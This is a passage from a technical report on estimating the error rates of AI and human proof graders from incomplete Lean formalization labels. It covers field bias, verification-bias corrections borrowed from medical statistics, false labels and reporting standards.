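Unresolved proofs are much more common in some fields than in others, so a grader's measured error rates mostly describe the fields that Lean handles well. A proof can go unlabelled because Lean cannot express its claim, because nobody completes the formal proof, or because its style of argument is hard to translate. If the grader is more or less accurate on these proofs than on the rest, its measured error rates will be wrong even if every label is right.

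### Fifty theorems from the Annals of Mathematics

Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues looked at how much current research Lean can state in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026). They read the 207 papers that the Annals, one of the top journals in pure mathematics, published between 2020 and mid-2026, and rated how hard it would be to formalize the statement of each paper's main theorem, but not its proof. A rating of 1 meant that Mathlib already had every definition the statement needs, and a 5 meant that supplying the definitions would be a major research project.

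They then spent ten months writing 50 of the statements in Lean by hand, starting with the easiest while trying to cover many fields. They put the resulting collection, AnnalsChallenge, on LeanEval, a public leaderboard where anyone can submit formal proofs.

| Difficulty of the statement | Papers | Statements formalized | Theorems with an accepted formal proof, 2 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
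| 1 | 40 | 36 | 28 |
| 2 | 37 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 56 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 207 | 50 | 40 |

More than a third of the papers are in the two hardest classes, where the team formalized nothing. The shares also differ greatly by field (a paper can count in several):

| Field | Papers | Formalized | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics | 13 | 8 | 61.5% |
| Convex and discrete geometry | 10 | 6 | 60.0% |
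| Number theory | 50 | 20 | 40.0% |
| Group theory | 20 | 8 | 40.0% |
| Probability | 14 | 4 | 28.6% |
| Algebraic geometry | 54 | 8 | 14.8% |
| Differential geometry | 27 | 3 | 11.1% |
| Partial differential equations | 29 | 2 | 6.9% |
| Topological groups and Lie groups | 16 | 0 | 0.0% |

These shares show what one expert team did in ten months, and a larger team could have done more. But the order of the fields probably reflects Mathlib's coverage fairly well, since the team tried to include as many fields as it could.

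This difficulty is much smaller for coursework. For *MathAdv*, a benchmark of undergraduate and graduate problems in 13 fields, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) formalized 298 of 321 problems and put off the other 23 because of gaps in Mathlib. The need to formalize might therefore remove 7% of the problems from a test of a homework grader, but most of the problems from a test of a grader of research papers.

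### Claims that Lean cannot yet express

Browning and colleagues write that theorems in symplectic geometry, Riemannian geometry, Lie theory and several other areas are "often essentially impossible to even state right now". Yuan and colleagues give an example from Riemannian geometry, where Mathlib lacks the Bishop–Gromov inequality, a basic result about how fast the volume of a ball can grow in a curved space.

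A formalizer can sometimes write the missing definitions. *Finite-time singularity formation for C^{1,α} solutions to the incompressible Euler equations*, one of the Annals papers, proves that certain solutions of the Euler equations, which describe the flow of an ideal fluid, break down in finite time. The Lean version of this theorem uses the project's own definition of a local solution.

Definitions like this are hard to get right because authors in some fields leave their conventions unstated. In work on differential equations, a "solution" may satisfy the equation at every point, or it may be one of several kinds of weak solution, which satisfy it only in an averaged sense. Browning and colleagues sometimes had to ask which the author meant because the paper didn't make it clear.

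After human review, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audited the 50 formalizations and found errors in 11 (22%, with a confidence interval of roughly 13% to 35%), which the team corrected before release. In another seven papers, they found that the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. For example, a theorem about the symmetries of random polynomials is false in degree 2. If such mistakes are more common in fields with many unstated conventions, those fields will have more wrong labels as well as fewer labels.

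Some mathematics missing from Mathlib can still be formalized. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) distinguishes among results that are missing altogether, results that exist in an unusable form, and results that follow quickly from existing ones. For example, Mathlib could express that a sequence of random variables converges in distribution to another random variable, but not to a limit specified only by its probability distribution, so the researchers filled that gap themselves.

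Library policy also affects which topics Mathlib covers. According to *Sequencelib* (2026), Mathlib's maintainers decided that results about Sylvester's sequence (2, 3, 7, 43, ..., where each term is one more than the product of the earlier ones) belonged in a separate library. Before concluding that a topic can't be labelled, a researcher should check other libraries and estimate how much work it would take to write the missing definitions.

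### Proofs that nobody completes

A theorem that is easy to state in Lean may be very hard to prove there. Several of the Annals theorems about finite groups have elementary statements, but their proofs depend on the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is more than ten thousand pages long and which nobody has formalized. This may be why eight of the 36 theorems with the easiest statements still had no formal proof in October, though the submitted proofs varied in budget and in the amount of human help.

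*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) is a more controlled test. Experts wrote Lean statements for 341 theorems from 24 advanced textbooks, lecture notes and similar sources, and nine models tried to prove them with a budget of up to $200 per theorem. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, proved 281, and the other eight together proved only one that it did not.

The results differ by field, but in a different pattern from the Annals results. Astra proved all 8 theorems from a course on partial differential equations and all 25 from one on high-dimensional statistics, but only 11 of 27 from one on elliptic curves. Browning and colleagues could state very few research theorems in partial differential equations, which had a perfect score here. Number theory did fairly well in the Annals, but elliptic curves, a branch of it, had the lowest score here. Part of the difference is that an introductory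 course on differential equations is far easier than an Annals paper. Still, the share of a field's theorems that can be stated is evidently a poor guide to the share that can be proved.

Arnal and colleagues conclude that success depends less on the field than on whether a model can build the missing theory. The models mostly succeed and fail on the same theorems, so none seems to specialize in a field. The field still matters for a test of graders, because theorems about elliptic curves drop out more often than theorems in statistics, whatever the reason.

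The longer Astra's formal proof of a theorem was, the fewer models proved the theorem. The labelled proofs will therefore tend to be those with short formal versions. If a grader misses more errors in long arguments, which seems likely, its measured false acceptance rate will be too low.

Incorrect proofs can also be easier to label than correct ones, since one counterexample is enough. Where the formal library covers little of a subject, most of the labelled proofs may be incorrect, and most of those will have errors that a small example can refute. A grader probably finds such errors easily too, which again makes the false acceptance rate look too low. The estimate of the false rejection rate will depend on very few correct proofs.

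Completion rates like these also overstate how many written arguments would get the label "correct", since provers can often prove a theorem without the written argument. In a comparison by Arnal and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 proved 204 theorems when it could read the textbook and 200 when it couldn't.

### Pictures, symmetry and "similarly"

Some arguments are hard to translate even when Mathlib has every definition they need. A well-known false proof that every triangle is isosceles seems to work only because the drawing puts some points in the wrong place. To translate any proof that relies on a drawing, the formalizer has to state where the points lie, which the text often omits. Putting the content of a diagram into Lean can be a research project in itself, as in *Capturing properties of planar diagrams in Lean proof assistant software* (2025).

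Appeals to symmetry are usually easier to formalize. If an author writes "we may assume that a ≤ b", the formalizer has to show that swapping a and b doesn't change the claim. This takes a line or two in simple cases but can take much longer when the symmetry involves a complicated construction.

The word "similarly" can stand for any amount of omitted work. Suppose a proof shows that the square of an even number is divisible by 4, since (2k)² = 4k², and continues "similarly, the square of an odd number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4". The second claim needs its own calculation, (2k + 1)² = 4(k² + k) + 1, but this is routine, so the rule for filling in steps allows the formalizer to add it. If "similarly" instead stands for a page of argument that needs a new construction, the formalizer has to record a gap, and the proof stays unresolved even though any expert would accept it.

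The labelled proofs will therefore be the ones that spell out their reasoning, and those are probably easier to grade. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that models frequently make mistakes on school competition problems that require reasoning directly about an image. If a grader has the same weakness, it will be least accurate on proofs that the score leaves out.

Comparing fields won't reveal the bias from proof style, because style varies within every field and even between proofs of the same theorem. Before formalization starts, the researcher can mark which proofs rely on a picture, an appeal to symmetry or an omitted case, and then check how many of them get labels.

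### A grader tested in two fields

Suppose a grader judges 500 proofs in combinatorics and 500 in partial differential equations. In each field, 100 of the proofs are incorrect, and the grader is much better at judging combinatorics. The researcher can label a random 60% of the combinatorics proofs and a random 10% of the proofs in partial differential equations, which is close to the shares of Annals statements that Browning and colleagues formalized.

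| | Combinatorics | Differential equations | Both fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect proofs accepted, all proofs | 10 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Incorrect proofs accepted, labelled proofs only | 6 of 60 | 5 of 10 | 11 of 70 (16%) |
| Correct proofs rejected, all proofs | 20 of 400 | 60 of 400 | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Correct proofs rejected, labelled proofs only | 12 of 240 | 6 of 40 | 18 of 280 (6%) |

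The measured false acceptance rate is only about half the true one, even though every label is right and the labelled proofs are typical of their fields. Combinatorics, where the grader is better, supplies half of the incorrect proofs but 60 of the 70 that have labels. If the grader had been better at differential equations instead, both measured rates would be too high.

The bias disappears if the grader is equally accurate in both fields or if the researcher labels the same share of each, but neither is likely. Yuan and colleagues found that models' success at proving theorems in Lean varies substantially by field. Judging written proofs is a different task, but graders' accuracy probably varies by field too.

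### Collections that exclude new definitions

Anyone who takes test problems from an existing formal collection may inherit this bias without noticing. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes one such collection, ArXivLean, which contains 41 theorems from the abstracts of recent research papers. One model picks out claims that seem expressible with the existing Mathlib. A second model translates them and is told to drop any claim that looks hard to formalize faithfully or needs substantial new definitions.

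This makes sense for a benchmark of theorem provers, which needs statements that people can trust. But someone who sees only the 41 remaining theorems can't tell how many claims the models dropped or which fields those claims came from. AnnalsChallenge is more useful here because it also counts the 157 papers that the team didn't formalize.

Requiring complete formal proofs would shrink such a collection further. In the spring of 2026, the best model proved only 17.1% of the ArXivLean theorems, all of which had already been found to be expressible in Lean.

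Other collections make similar choices. Lean's *Problems*, the catalogue for LeanEval, favours statements that can mostly be written with existing Mathlib definitions. Arnal and colleagues looked for theorems that go beyond Mathlib but are close enough to theory already in Mathlib for a model to make progress, and they caution that AutoformBench doesn't represent all of advanced mathematics. To test a grader, it is better to start from the proofs it actually receives and record every one that drops out.

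### Coverage changed quickly in 2026

*Lean Finder* (2025) reports that Mathlib had over 110,000 definitions and 230,000 theorems in October 2025. *Formalization of non-Archimedean functional analysis 1* (2026) reports 133,810 definitions and 281,979 theorems in July 2026, so the library grew by more than a fifth in nine months.

Provers seem to have improved faster. The leading system on Lean's leaderboard for LeanEval had solved 45 problems in early June 2026, and the leader in early September had solved 264. Some of that rise comes from the Annals theorems, which were added to the catalogue in August. AutoformBench gives a fairer comparison because its theorems are fixed. Claude Opus 4.8, from May, proved 150 of them and GPT-6 Astra, from September, proved 281, although Astra ran at a higher reasoning setting.

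The newer of those two models proved 18 of the 24 theorems from a number theory course, up from 3 with the older model, and all 25 from the statistics course, up from 21. If each proved theorem led to one label, the statistics course's share of the labels would have fallen from 14% to 9%, while the number theory course's share would have risen from 2% to 6%.

Better provers can't help with a claim that can't be stated in Lean because the library lacks the necessary definitions. Auguste Poiroux of the start-up Math, Inc. said in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work* that many areas still lacked these building blocks, even though his company's system had just turned a paper on packing spheres in 24 dimensions into about 120,000 lines of Lean. If provers keep improving faster than the library grows, missing definitions will account for a growing share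 of the unresolved proofs.

These changes can make the same grader appear to get worse. In the example with two fields, suppose that a year later the researcher can label 40% of the proofs about differential equations instead of 10%. The labelled incorrect proofs now include 40 from that field, of which the grader accepts 20, so its measured false acceptance rate rises from 16% to 26% (26 of 100). A new grader that differs only in accepting 40% of the incorrect proofs about differential equations would have a measured rate of 22%, so it would look worse than the old grader did a year earlier, at 16%, even though it is better.

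Researchers comparing two graders should therefore run both on the same labelled proofs. If the old grader is no longer available, they should use only proofs that both graders have judged and that had labels on both dates.

It also helps to fix the version of Mathlib. Lean's repository for LeanEval supports two versions of Lean, each with its own version of Mathlib. An automatic check confirms that the statements compile with both, but not that they mean the same thing in both. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* is a good example of record-keeping. Its undated claims about what Mathlib contains all refer to a single saved version, and dated notes cover later changes. Lean checks at every build that the results listed as present are still there. Claims that a result is absent are less certain because they rely on searches that found nothing.

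### Field-by-field rates, reweighting and expert samples

The simplest remedy is to report error rates separately for each field, along with the share of proofs that got labels. In the example, a reader would see false acceptance rates of 10% and 50% and know not to trust the grader on differential equations.

The fields need to be fairly narrow. *FATE* (2025), a series of algebra benchmarks, describes Lean as particularly suitable for advanced algebra, but Browning and colleagues formalized 40% of the papers in group theory, 15% in algebraic geometry and none in Lie groups. A single rate for "algebra" would therefore mostly describe group theory. But very narrow fields contain too few proofs to give a useful rate. For example, two of the AutoformBench sources contributed only two theorems each.

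If the researcher needs one overall error rate, reweighting can correct for the different shares of each field that have labels. Each labelled proof gets a weight of 1 divided by the labelled share of its field. The 6 wrongly accepted proofs in combinatorics then count as 6/0.6 = 10, and the 5 in differential equations count as 5/0.1 = 50. The same weights turn the 70 labelled incorrect proofs into 200, so the estimate is 60/200, or 30%, which is the true rate.

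But the corrected figure depends heavily on ten proofs. Five acceptances out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 24% to 76%, so from this uncertainty alone the overall rate could be between 17% and 43%. Reweighting also assumes that the labelled proofs in each field are typical of that field, which is false if the long proofs or the ones with pictures have dropped out. It can't produce an estimate for a field with no labels.

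The best available remedy is to have experts grade a random sample of the proofs Lean can't label. In the example, 450 proofs about differential equations have no label and 90 of them are incorrect, so a random sample of 100 would contain about 20 incorrect proofs. If the grader had accepted 10 of those, the interval for the share of incorrect proofs it accepts would be roughly 30% to 70% from this sample alone, so a precise estimate needs a larger sample. At the QEDBench graders' pace of three quarters of an hour per proof, grading 100 proofs would take 75 hours, and research proofs would take much longer.

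The experts should work without seeing any model's comments. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, the reviewers of model-written solutions to the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad could read the explanations of three model graders. For two geometry problems whose solutions had pages of algebra, the reviewers assumed that the three models had together found every relevant error. This was a reasonable way to save time, but the resulting marks can't reveal an error that all three models missed.

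The researcher can estimate the experts' error rate by mixing in proofs that already have formal labels and counting how often the experts disagree with those labels. This check is imperfect because experts may be less accurate on the proofs that Lean can't handle. The researcher should therefore report grader error rates based on expert marks separately from those based on formal labels, and list any field that has neither as untested.

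## Calculating a grader's error rates from incomplete labels

After the formal work, the researcher has the grader's verdict on every proof but a formal label on only some of them, and a few of those labels are wrong. The error rates depend heavily on how the researcher deals with these gaps. Suppose a grader accepts 400 of 1,000 proofs and rejects 600, and the attempts to formalize them end like this:

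| | Formalized | Confirmed error | Unresolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | A = 240 | B = 20 | U = 140 | 400 |
| Rejected | C = 30 | D = 270 | W = 300 | 600 |

Medical statisticians have studied this problem because doctors often give the definitive test for a disease to only some of the patients who took a cheaper test. Their methods apply to proof graders if we treat an incorrect proof as a sick patient and a rejection as a positive test result. The false acceptance rate is the share of sick patients that the cheaper test misses, and the false rejection rate is the share of healthy patients that it flags.

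### Leaving out the unresolved proofs or extending the labels to them

The simplest calculation uses only the resolved proofs:

False acceptance rate = B / (B + D) = 20/290 = 6.9%

False rejection rate = C / (A + C) = 30/270 = 11.1%

But the researcher resolved 65% of the accepted proofs and only 50% of the rejected ones, so accepted proofs are overrepresented in these figures. In medicine this is called partial verification, and it can badly distort results. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) describes a study in which 487 emergency patients with chest pain took a stress test for heart disease. Only 78 then had the definitive test, including 62.5% of the patients with a positive stress test and 6.9% of those with a negative one. Among these 78, the stress test had caught 74% of the patients with heart disease, but the corrected estimate was 24%.

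According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a review found this bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It assumes that among proofs with the same verdict, the unresolved ones are wrong as often as the resolved ones. The researcher can then extend the resolved proportions to the whole group:

Incorrect accepted proofs = 400 × B / (A + B) = 400 × 20/260 = 30.8

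Incorrect rejected proofs = 600 × D / (C + D) = 600 × 270/300 = 540

This leaves 369.2 correct proofs that the grader accepted and 60 that it rejected. The false acceptance rate is therefore 30.8/570.8, or 5.4%, and the false rejection rate is 60/429.2, or 14.0%.

The share of accepted proofs that are wrong is 20/260, or 7.7%, with or without the correction. Someone deciding whether to rely on an acceptance needs this number, not the false acceptance rate. It applies only to batches with a similar mix of good and bad proofs, because even a careful grader's acceptances will often be wrong if nearly all the proofs it reads are bad.

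Both estimates also depend on only 20 confirmed errors among the accepted proofs. From sampling error alone, the 7.7% could range from about 5% to 12%. A very good grader might have only two or three confirmed errors. A simulation study, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found that corrections of this kind fail when there are few false negatives, which correspond to false acceptances here.

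### The range without any assumption

If we assume nothing about the unresolved proofs, the 140 that the grader accepted could all be correct or all be wrong. The share of accepted proofs that are wrong is therefore between 20/400 (5%) and 160/400 (40%).

Both error rates are lowest if the grader was right about every unresolved proof and highest if it was wrong about every one:

| | Grader right about all unresolved proofs | Grader wrong about all unresolved proofs |
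|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | B / (B + D + W) = 20/590 = 3.4% | (B + U) / (B + U + D) = 160/430 = 37.2% |
| False rejection rate | C / (A + C + U) = 30/410 = 7.3% | (C + W) / (A + C + W) = 330/570 = 57.9% |

Kosinski and Barnhart proposed this calculation for medical tests in 2003. Alonzo shows that in the heart study, the uncorrected figures fall outside the range, so no set of results for the untested patients could have produced them.

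The ranges are too wide to be very useful by themselves, but they show how much of any narrower estimate comes from assumptions. They are also a good reason to keep trying to resolve proofs. If the researcher resolved 100 more of the accepted proofs, the range for the share of accepted proofs that are wrong would narrow from 35 percentage points to 10.

### Why the unresolved proofs are probably worse

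The Begg–Greenes correction is reasonable when a doctor's decision to order the definitive test depends only on the first test's result. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues point out in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that researchers can't test this assumption with the data they have, because they would need the missing results to do so.

The assumption is probably false for proofs. A biopsy usually gives an answer whether or not the patient is sick, but an incorrect proof stays unresolved unless somebody confirms an error in it. Many incorrect proofs contain no refutable claim. They assume something that may well be true without proving it, so the formalizer can neither complete the proof nor refute it. Unjustified assumptions are the most common kind of error in the data of Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues.

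The accepted proofs are the main concern, because an error that the grader missed is probably subtle and so hard to refute. The 140 unresolved proofs are therefore probably wrong more often than the 260 resolved ones, and the corrected false acceptance rate of 5.4% is probably too low. Among the rejected proofs, it is less clear how the unresolved ones differ from the resolved ones. Blatant errors are easy to notice and to refute, and a correct proof that the grader rejected may be oddly written and so hard to formalize. Both effects would make the unresolved proofs correct more often, as would incidental failures that leave correct proofs unresolved.

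One can put a number on the assumption. Let k be an incorrect proof's chance of being resolved divided by a correct proof's chance, among proofs with the same verdict. Then

wrong share among accepted proofs = (B/k) / (A + B/k).

If k is 1, this gives the Begg and Greenes estimate of 7.7%. If k is 1/2, meaning incorrect proofs are half as likely to be resolved as correct ones, it gives 40/280, or 14%. It gives 80/320, or 25%, at k = 1/4 and reaches the upper limit of 40% at k = 1/8. Zhou introduced a correction of this kind in 1993, but Alonzo notes that researchers seldom know the ratio.

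### Grading a random sample of the unresolved proofs

Expert grading removes the need to guess k. Suppose experts grade 50 of the 140 unresolved accepted proofs and 50 of the 300 unresolved rejected ones, both chosen at random. They find that 15 of the accepted proofs (30%) and 45 of the rejected ones (90%) are wrong. The estimates become:

Incorrect accepted proofs = 20 + 0.30 × 140 = 62

Incorrect rejected proofs = 270 + 0.90 × 300 = 540

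The false acceptance rate is now 62/602, or 10.3%, almost twice the Begg–Greenes figure. The false rejection rate is 60/398, or 15.1%. The share of accepted proofs that are wrong is 62/400, or 15.5%. The expert sample gives an interval of roughly 12% to 20% for this share, which is still imprecise but much narrower than 5% to 40%.

The sample has to be random, or the bias towards easy proofs returns. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also tests its corrections on random samples, revealing between 5% and 40% of a collection's human labels.

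Combining formal labels with expert marks is a problem if the two define "incorrect" differently, as they may. De Groot and colleagues discuss a study of a physical test for elbow fractures. Patients with a positive result had an X-ray, while most of those with a negative result got a telephone call about a week later. The published analysis treated both follow-ups as equally good. But 181 patients with a negative result had been X-rayed anyway, and a reanalysis based on X-rays alone found that a negative result was less reliable than reported, below the 97% that doctors wanted. De Groot and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for each reference test. Here, that means reporting that 20 of the 62 estimated errors come from formal labels and 42 from expert marks.

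Experts also miss errors, but we can correct for this if we know how often it happens. The model-based review in *Beyond Compilation* had missed about one in six confirmed errors, so the paper divides the number of errors the review found by 0.825 to put an upper limit on the true number. If the experts in our example also caught 82.5% of errors and raised no false alarms, the 15 errors they found would imply a total of about 18, and the false acceptance rate would rise from 10.3% to 11.6%.

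### When some of the labels are false

The calculation so far assumes that every formal label is correct. Now suppose that 5% of the 240 formalized accepted proofs, or 12 proofs, are incorrect because the formal statement was too weak or the formalization silently repaired an error. The share of resolved accepted proofs that are incorrect then rises from 7.7% (20/260) to 12.3% (32/260), and the false acceptance rate among resolved proofs rises from 6.9% to 10.6% (32/302).

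The change is large because formalized proofs outnumber confirmed errors by twelve to one among the accepted proofs. The rejected proofs include more confirmed errors than formalized proofs. If 5% of those 270 confirmed errors were false alarms, the correct share among resolved rejected proofs would rise from 10% to 14.5%.

A false-label rate of 5% is a plausible assumption. Mei and Douglas had experts review the statements that their tests flagged. The experts found translation defects in 18 of the 245 statements labeled correct in the *Beyond Compilation* data (7%), but in only one of 163 from ProofNet. These figures are minimums because the experts read only flagged statements, and the figures also exclude silent repairs.

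False "incorrect" labels are more common when nobody confirms the errors. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check steps that their procedure had marked as mathematical errors. The model judged 13 of 30 steps to be sound in each of the two largest classes of error.

The standard correction for an imperfect test comes from Rogan and Gladen, in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), who showed that the share of positive results is a bad estimate of how many people have a disease. For formal labels, let p be the share of proofs labelled "correct". Let q₁ be the share of correct proofs that get that label, and let q₀ be the share of incorrect proofs labelled "incorrect". Then

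true share of correct proofs = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Among the resolved accepted proofs, p is 240/260, or 92.3%. Every correct proof is labelled correctly in this example, so q₁ is 1. Only 20 of the 32 incorrect proofs are labelled incorrect, so q₀ is 62.5%. The formula gives 87.7% correct and 12.3% wrong, which matches the true rates.

A false-label rate of 5% thus means that more than a third of the incorrect accepted proofs passed the formal check. A researcher can easily miss this by measuring q₀ on unrepresentative proofs. Suppose they plant obvious errors, find that the labels catch 95% of them, and use that figure for q₀. The formula then estimates that 8.1% of accepted proofs are incorrect instead of 12.3%, so most of the bias remains.

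### When the grader and the labels share errors

In this example, all 12 false labels are on proofs that the grader also got wrong. The table compares this case with one where the 12 false labels are split between the accepted and rejected proofs in proportion to the number of incorrect proofs in each group. The table uses only resolved proofs.

| | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
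| True rates | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Measured, false labels on the grader's own mistakes | 6.9% | 11.1% |
| Measured, false labels spread proportionally | 10.6% | 15.1% |

Unrelated label errors raise only the false rejection rate, as the weak statements did earlier, but shared errors hide a third of the false acceptances. In general, let F be the true false acceptance rate, s the share of wrongly accepted proofs that the labels also pass, and t the share of rightly rejected proofs that the labels pass. If no correct proof is labelled "incorrect", then

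measured false acceptance rate = F(1 − s) / [F(1 − s) + (1 − F)(1 − t)].

When s and t are equal, they cancel out. When s is larger than t, the measured rate is too low. If every proof that the grader wrongly accepts is labeled correct, the measured rate is zero, whatever the true rate is.

Much evidence suggests that models share errors. On the 200 test proofs of Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, four commercial models each disagreed with at least one step label on between 20% and 28% of the proofs. If their mistakes were independent, we would expect all four to disagree with the labels on fewer than one of the 200 proofs, but they did so on 26. Some of those proofs may be harder, and some of the labels may be wrong, so the 26 are not necessarily all shared mistakes, and we can't tell from this comparison which ones are. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) similarly reports that 14 models checking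 other models' outputs all missed the same 26% of the invalid outputs.

Methods that go back to Dawid and Skene in 1979 can estimate a grader's error rates without a trusted reference. They treat the grader, the formal label and a third judge as three imperfect tests, and assume that each test does better than chance and that the tests make their mistakes independently. Three yes-or-no tests produce eight patterns of answers, whose shares add up to 100%, so there are seven independent numbers. Under these assumptions, that is enough to estimate the seven unknowns, which are the share of correct proofs and two error rates for each test.

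*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that without assumptions about how language models' errors depend on each other, the share of correct items could be anything from 0% to 100%, whatever the models answer. Adding more models doesn't narrow this range, because the same answers would result if all the models were responding to something unrelated to correctness, such as polished prose.

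Outside evidence about the labels' error rates helps even if it only sets limits on them. Let p be the share of proofs the labels pass. If the labels pass at least a share a of correct proofs and catch at least a share b of incorrect ones, the true share of correct proofs lies between (p + b − 1)/b and p/a. Suppose an audit of accepted proofs establishes that a is at least 98% and b at least 60%. Then between 5.8% and 12.8% of the 260 resolved accepted proofs are wrong, with no assumption about independence.

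Such an audit is therefore most useful for proofs that the grader accepted and somebody formalized, because shared errors are hidden there. If experts check 100 of the 240 and find five false labels, the share of resolved accepted proofs that are wrong is 12.3%, with an interval of roughly 10% to 18%.

### Using the rates on new proofs

People often measure a grader so that they can use it to score a theorem-proving model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, observe that researchers usually report the share of answers a model judge accepts as if it were the share that are correct. They apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to the judge instead. With a for the false acceptance rate, r for the false rejection rate and p for the share of proofs accepted, the estimated share of correct proofs is

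θ = (p − a) / (1 − a − r).

If the grader in our example accepts 70% of a new model's proofs, we can use the error rates from the expert sample, 10.3% and 15.1%, to estimate that 80% of the proofs are correct, so the raw score is ten points too low.

A confidence interval has to reflect the size of the new batch, n, and the numbers of incorrect and correct proofs used to measure the grader, m₀ and m₁. If those proofs were a random sample with true labels, the squared standard error would be approximately

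[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²a(1 − a)/m₀ + θ²r(1 − r)/m₁] / (1 − a − r)².

Running the grader on more proofs shrinks only the first term. For a judge that accepts 30% of the answers and has error rates of 30% and 10%, Lee and colleagues calculate that an interval narrower than ten percentage points requires about 200 labelled examples. They suggest labelling a few correct and a few incorrect answers first, then labelling more of whichever kind adds more uncertainty. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also combines a small expert-labelled set with many cheap judgments, and adds limits on how bad the judge can be.

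The denominator, 1 − a − r, is about 0.75 here. It is close to 0 for a grader that barely beats chance, and small errors in a or r then cause huge errors in the estimate.

A worse problem arises when researchers use one set of error rates to compare two models. Suppose 60% of model X's proofs are correct and the grader's measured rates apply to them. Only 50% of model Y's proofs are correct, but they are so persuasive that the grader accepts 40% of the incorrect ones. Using the rates measured on X, the formula estimates that 60% of X's proofs and 70% of Y's are correct.

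Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. On biology questions from a standard benchmark, a model judge distinguished right from wrong answers much better for one model than for another. Using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model's answers and reporting how much the judge's quality differs between them. For graders, this means formalizing some proofs from every model in the comparison, which is a lot of work but hard to avoid.

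### What a report should state

The example now has several sets of error rates. The last row combines the expert sample with the 12 false labels, which makes 74 incorrect proofs among the 400 accepted ones.

| Method | Wrong share among accepted proofs | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved proofs only | 7.7% | 6.9% | 11.1% |
| Resolved proportions extended | 7.7% | 5.4% | 14.0% |
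| No assumption about unresolved proofs | 5–40% | 3.4–37.2% | 7.3–57.9% |
| Expert sample of unresolved proofs | 15.5% | 10.3% | 15.1% |
| Expert sample and 5% false labels | 18.5% | 12.1% | 15.5% |

If a report gives only the first row, readers can't work out the others. It should include:

- the six counts in the first table, how the researcher sampled the proofs, and who or what wrote them;
- the standard for a correct proof, including the rule for filling in steps and the cut-off for partial credit;
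- the error rates with no assumption about the unresolved proofs, followed by the best estimate and the assumption behind it;
- how the resolved and unresolved proofs differ in length, field and style, with any reweighting by field;
- the size and results of the expert sample, separately from the formal labels;
- the share of false labels that an audit found, separately for accepted and rejected proofs;
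- which models graded, translated, judged and audited the proofs, and which of them belong to the same family;
- confidence intervals that allow for all of these samples and treat the theorem, not the proof, as the unit, since proofs of the same theorem share a translation.

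## What formal labels have shown about model and human graders

In the most direct comparison so far between model graders and Lean-derived labels, four commercial models disagreed with the labels on 20% to 28% of the proofs. Much of that disagreement probably comes from faulty labels. No one has run a comparable test on human graders, but formalization has exposed errors in several proofs that referees had accepted.

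### How LeanPRM labels a proof

The comparison comes from LeanPRM, a project by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues. A model wrote each sentence of a proof together with its Lean step, without seeing Lean's response. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote most of the proofs, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote an earlier batch. The project labeled every step of a proof "correct" if all the Lean steps passed and a second model call confirmed that the prose matched them.

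If a step failed, the second call used the error message to label the failure a mathematical error, repair the Lean line, or discard the proof because the statement was ill-posed or the prose and the Lean code described different mathematics. It had one attempt at a repair, in which it could fix a bracket, a renamed identifier or a type annotation, but could not switch to another tactic or supply an extra fact. It therefore could not repair a true step that needed a stronger tactic.

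In the second call, the model also assigned each error to one of ten classes. Six are mathematical, such as a missing case or a false algebraic identity, and four concern the formalization. For example, one attempted proof that 2^d − 1 divides 2^n − 1 whenever d divides n used the fact that x − y divides x^m − y^m. The Lean line cited this fact in a form that the installed version of Mathlib doesn't accept, so the step failed, and the model classed the error as a misapplied theorem.

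To find out which classes to trust, the researchers took thirty failed steps from each of six classes and asked Claude Opus 5 whether a strong grader would accept the steps.

| Class of the first error | Steps judged sound | Share of incorrect proofs before filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Formal: rewriting in the wrong direction | 28 of 30 | 2.7% |
| Formal: misapplied theorem | 26 of 30 | 9.2% |
| Formal: other | 26 of 30 | 9.5% |
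| Formal: misused automation | 23 of 30 | 13.4% |
| Mathematical: unjustified assumption | 13 of 30 | 21.3% |
| Mathematical: invalid inequality bound | 13 of 30 | 11.3% |

The researchers then removed every proof whose first failure was in one of the four formal classes, leaving 10,634 of the 13,007 proofs. They kept the two classes at the bottom of the table, where the judge had found more than 40% of the steps sound. They attribute these verdicts mostly to correct steps that failed in Lean for formal reasons and were misclassified by the second call. Leniency seems an unlikely explanation, because the judge was told that a proof checker had flagged each step, which would tend to make it look harder for an error.

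LeanPRM labels proofs incorrect without requiring a confirmed error, so a stricter procedure would leave many of them unresolved. Its "correct" labels look much more reliable, since the judge disputed only one of the 52 it reread. However, one training proof labelled correct contains an explicit `sorry`. No test proof labelled correct does, though the researchers didn't check for placeholders hidden in cited lemmas.

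### Four commercial models on 200 proofs

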